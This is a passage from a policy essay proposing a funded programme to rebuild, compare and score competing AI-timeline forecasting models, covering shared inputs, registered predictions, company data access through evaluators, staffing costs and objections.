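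Other people should then rebuild the model. Rerunning the original code would show whether the published numbers are reproducible. Writing new code from the model's description would also show where the description and the original code differ. For example, the *AI 2027* forecasters described a fitted curve that their code never used. Kwa and Tadepalli have both published code, so a rebuild could start there.

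Past data offer only a limited test of a forecasting model, as Kwa acknowledged about his own, so most scoring has to use predictions that teams register in advance.

A good first question would be whether AI contributed to a sudden drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which was disputed in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, and OpenAI had published it for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that one measure of loss, log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) objected that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. That would produce a sudden drop without any help from AI.

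The two explanations lead to different predictions. Log-perplexity will fall by about 0.078 over six months if the faster pace continues, and by about 0.011 if the old pace returns. People who believe OpenAI was using up a backlog should say when they expect the backlog to run out, because otherwise they could explain either result.

The blogger nostalgebraist, another outsider, proposes a similar explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's public capabilities index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same one-off benefit from a new training method, only later. Both objections came from people with no special access, which suggests that outsiders can quickly offer rival interpretations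 of published data.

### Teams that start elsewhere

Ten new teams that all extended METR's time horizons would add little. Sarma and colleagues suggest recruiting econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex-systems researchers. A funder could go further and reserve two in five places for teams whose models use neither comparisons with the brain nor time horizons. One team might start from how long earlier technologies took to change workplaces, and another from employers' records of which tasks they have handed to AI.

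Without such a rule, the same people are likely to do much of the new work. Cotra, who built Biological Anchors, and Tom Cunningham, who led work on one of the 2026 economic models, both contributed to METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss data. Their experience probably made the analysis better and faster, but it did not add an independent approach.

### What companies publish now

AI companies have started to publish more of the data modellers need. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what Anthropic and OpenAI report about AI's role in their research. On 4 December, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) added Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. METR also publishes its measurements and reviews.

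| Publisher | Data useful to modellers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pretraining loss over time, staff productivity, AI's role in development, resources used |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss for 13 models, staff productivity, speed of experiments, use of coding agents, success rates by length of task |
| METR | Time horizons, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, reviews of company reports |

Modellers cannot simply combine these figures. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own code, so a company that uses different text will get numbers on a different scale. Loss also leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

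The figures on automation are even harder to compare because, as Tadepalli notes, each company reports different statistics. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only the totals, so he could not use the categories in his model.

### Using data that companies keep secret

Companies could agree on standard internal measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14. Modellers would benefit most from four of them: how many researchers companies have, how those researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computation between uses, and what share of research spending goes on computation instead of people. Data on how Anthropic divides its computation, for example, would help show whether its researchers had more computation for experiments when the company's progress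 sped up.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of these measures and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record how far AI has automated their research in formats they could later share. They warn that no company may want to go first, because rivals or regulators could use the figures. They suggest industry-wide voluntary commitments, or agreements that governments help to arrange. Kaplan's decision to respond to OpenAI "in kind" is encouraging, although two loss curves are much less sensitive than a full account of research spending.

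A standard measure also has to measure the right thing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Counting code can also mislead, because more code is not the same as faster research. A commenter on Kwa's post about Anthropic said that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

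*Audited summaries* let readers use a company's conclusions without seeing all the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor who can publish a specific disagreement is much more useful than one who can only approve or reject the whole document.

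*Access for evaluators* goes further, because evaluators can do their own analysis. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Competing modellers could similarly send their code to an evaluator inside an AI company, who would run it on the confidential data and publish only the resulting dates. No one seems to have proposed this for timeline models.

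The evaluator would have to avoid publishing dates precise enough to reveal the inputs. In the worked experiment, anyone told that the answer was 5.6 years could calculate that growth was 12-fold a year. If the evaluator rounded the answer to "five to seven years", a reader could tell only that growth was between about 7-fold and 16-fold a year. Limiting the number of runs would also help, because a modeller who could submit hundreds of slightly different programs could gradually work out the inputs.

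### What it would cost

Epoch AI and Forethought, the two comparable organisations with published figures, spend or budget about $240,000 and $320,000 per person each year, respectively. The staffing figures below are rough guesses, except in the company access row, which uses METR's assessment at Anthropic as a guide. Bot Mutiny's figures for that assessment come to about half a person-year.

| Work | Full-time staff | Reasoning |
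|---|---|---|
| Data releases | 3 | One each for computation, algorithms, and AI's abilities and use |
| Experiments, software and scoring | 3 | A small central office |
| Modelling | 15 | Five teams of three |
| Rebuilding and audits | 3 | One team, working through the models in turn |
| Company access | 4 | Two assessments a year at each of four companies |
| Total | 28 | |

At those rates, 28 people would cost $6.7–9.0 million a year, excluding prizes and unusually heavy computing. Epoch AI raised $10.3 million in 2025, so the field's existing donors could realistically fund a programme of this size. A grant as large as the one Coefficient Giving made to Epoch AI in October 2026 would cover it for roughly two and a half to three and a half years.

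A pilot would be much cheaper. Suppose three people run a central office for six months, and someone spends a month running the standard experiments on each of the eight models described earlier. That is about 2.2 person-years, or $0.5–0.7 million. Recruiting 15 good modellers, including some who doubt that AGI is near, may be harder than raising the money.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that AGI may arrive before the programme produces results. Sarma and colleagues write of their own recommendations that "under the shortest timelines, most of them will not matter", but they think building something unnecessary would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting something useful. That argument works well for a pilot that costs less than a million dollars and reports by mid-2027. It is weaker for a five-year programme, which would also take skilled people away from other work.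 Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 should fund the quick parts first, but there is an equal chance that the slow parts would still be useful.

Shared inputs may also produce shared errors. If every team assumes growth of 12-fold a year and the true figure is 8-fold, both teams in the worked experiment would give dates that are too early for the same reason. Team A would answer 5.6 years instead of 6.6, and Team B 3.9 instead of 4.6. Each team should therefore submit one run with the common inputs and another with the inputs it believes. The organisers would use the common runs to explain why the models differ, and count only the others as forecasts. Teams might still drift towards the common values because they are convenient, so the organisers should publish how far each team departs from them.

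Scoring may also reward caution. Even if the scoring rule gives a team its best expected score for reporting what it believes, a team that worries about its reputation may prefer to be wrong along with everyone else, as economic forecasters may do with recessions. A single large prize creates the opposite problem, because a team that agrees with the rest has little chance of finishing first and may do better by exaggerating. The organisers could reduce both problems by keeping submissions secret until the deadline, paying every team that meets the standard, and publishing how much each model improves the combined forecast.

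A model may differ from the others only in what it predicts for 2029. Until then, it will score no better than a simple trend, even if it is right. Short-range scores should therefore influence how much weight a model gets, but they should not decide which teams keep their funding.

Influential forecasts could also speed up a race to build AGI, although Sarma and colleagues think that shared expectations can help people coordinate safety research. Competing models might reduce this risk, because a range of results is less dramatic than one vivid scenario. But if several independent models all predicted AGI within two years, companies and governments would probably take them more seriously than they take any single forecast today.

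Publishing results is more dangerous when the models use company data. If a published analysis showed exactly which bottleneck was slowing research, every developer would learn where to invest. Evaluators could give such results to governments in confidence and publish only the effect on the forecast date for AGI. Secrecy would achieve less for models built from public data, because the companies already have better information about their own progress.

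### What could happen within months

Several parts of this programme need no new institutions. Epoch AI and METR could freeze a first release of inputs within weeks, since most of the data are already public. In that time, someone could also compile the table of assumptions that Sarma and colleagues recommend. Teams whose models have working code could then run the four experiments in one to three months. Rebuilding Kwa's small model should take days, while rebuilding the AI Futures Model might take months.

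Teams could also register predictions in early 2027 for the end of June and have their first scores in July. A single round would give little evidence about which model is best, but it would test the rules and reveal badly worded questions. The epidemic hubs had years of flu seasons to learn about such problems before COVID-19.

Agreements with companies would take longer, and their timing would depend on the companies. An evaluator could start by asking to run one outside model during an already planned assessment. Teams with different premises would probably need a year or more to learn the subject and build a model worth comparing. A funder that wants their results by 2028 would have to start recruiting them now, before the pilot has shown whether the rest of the programme works.
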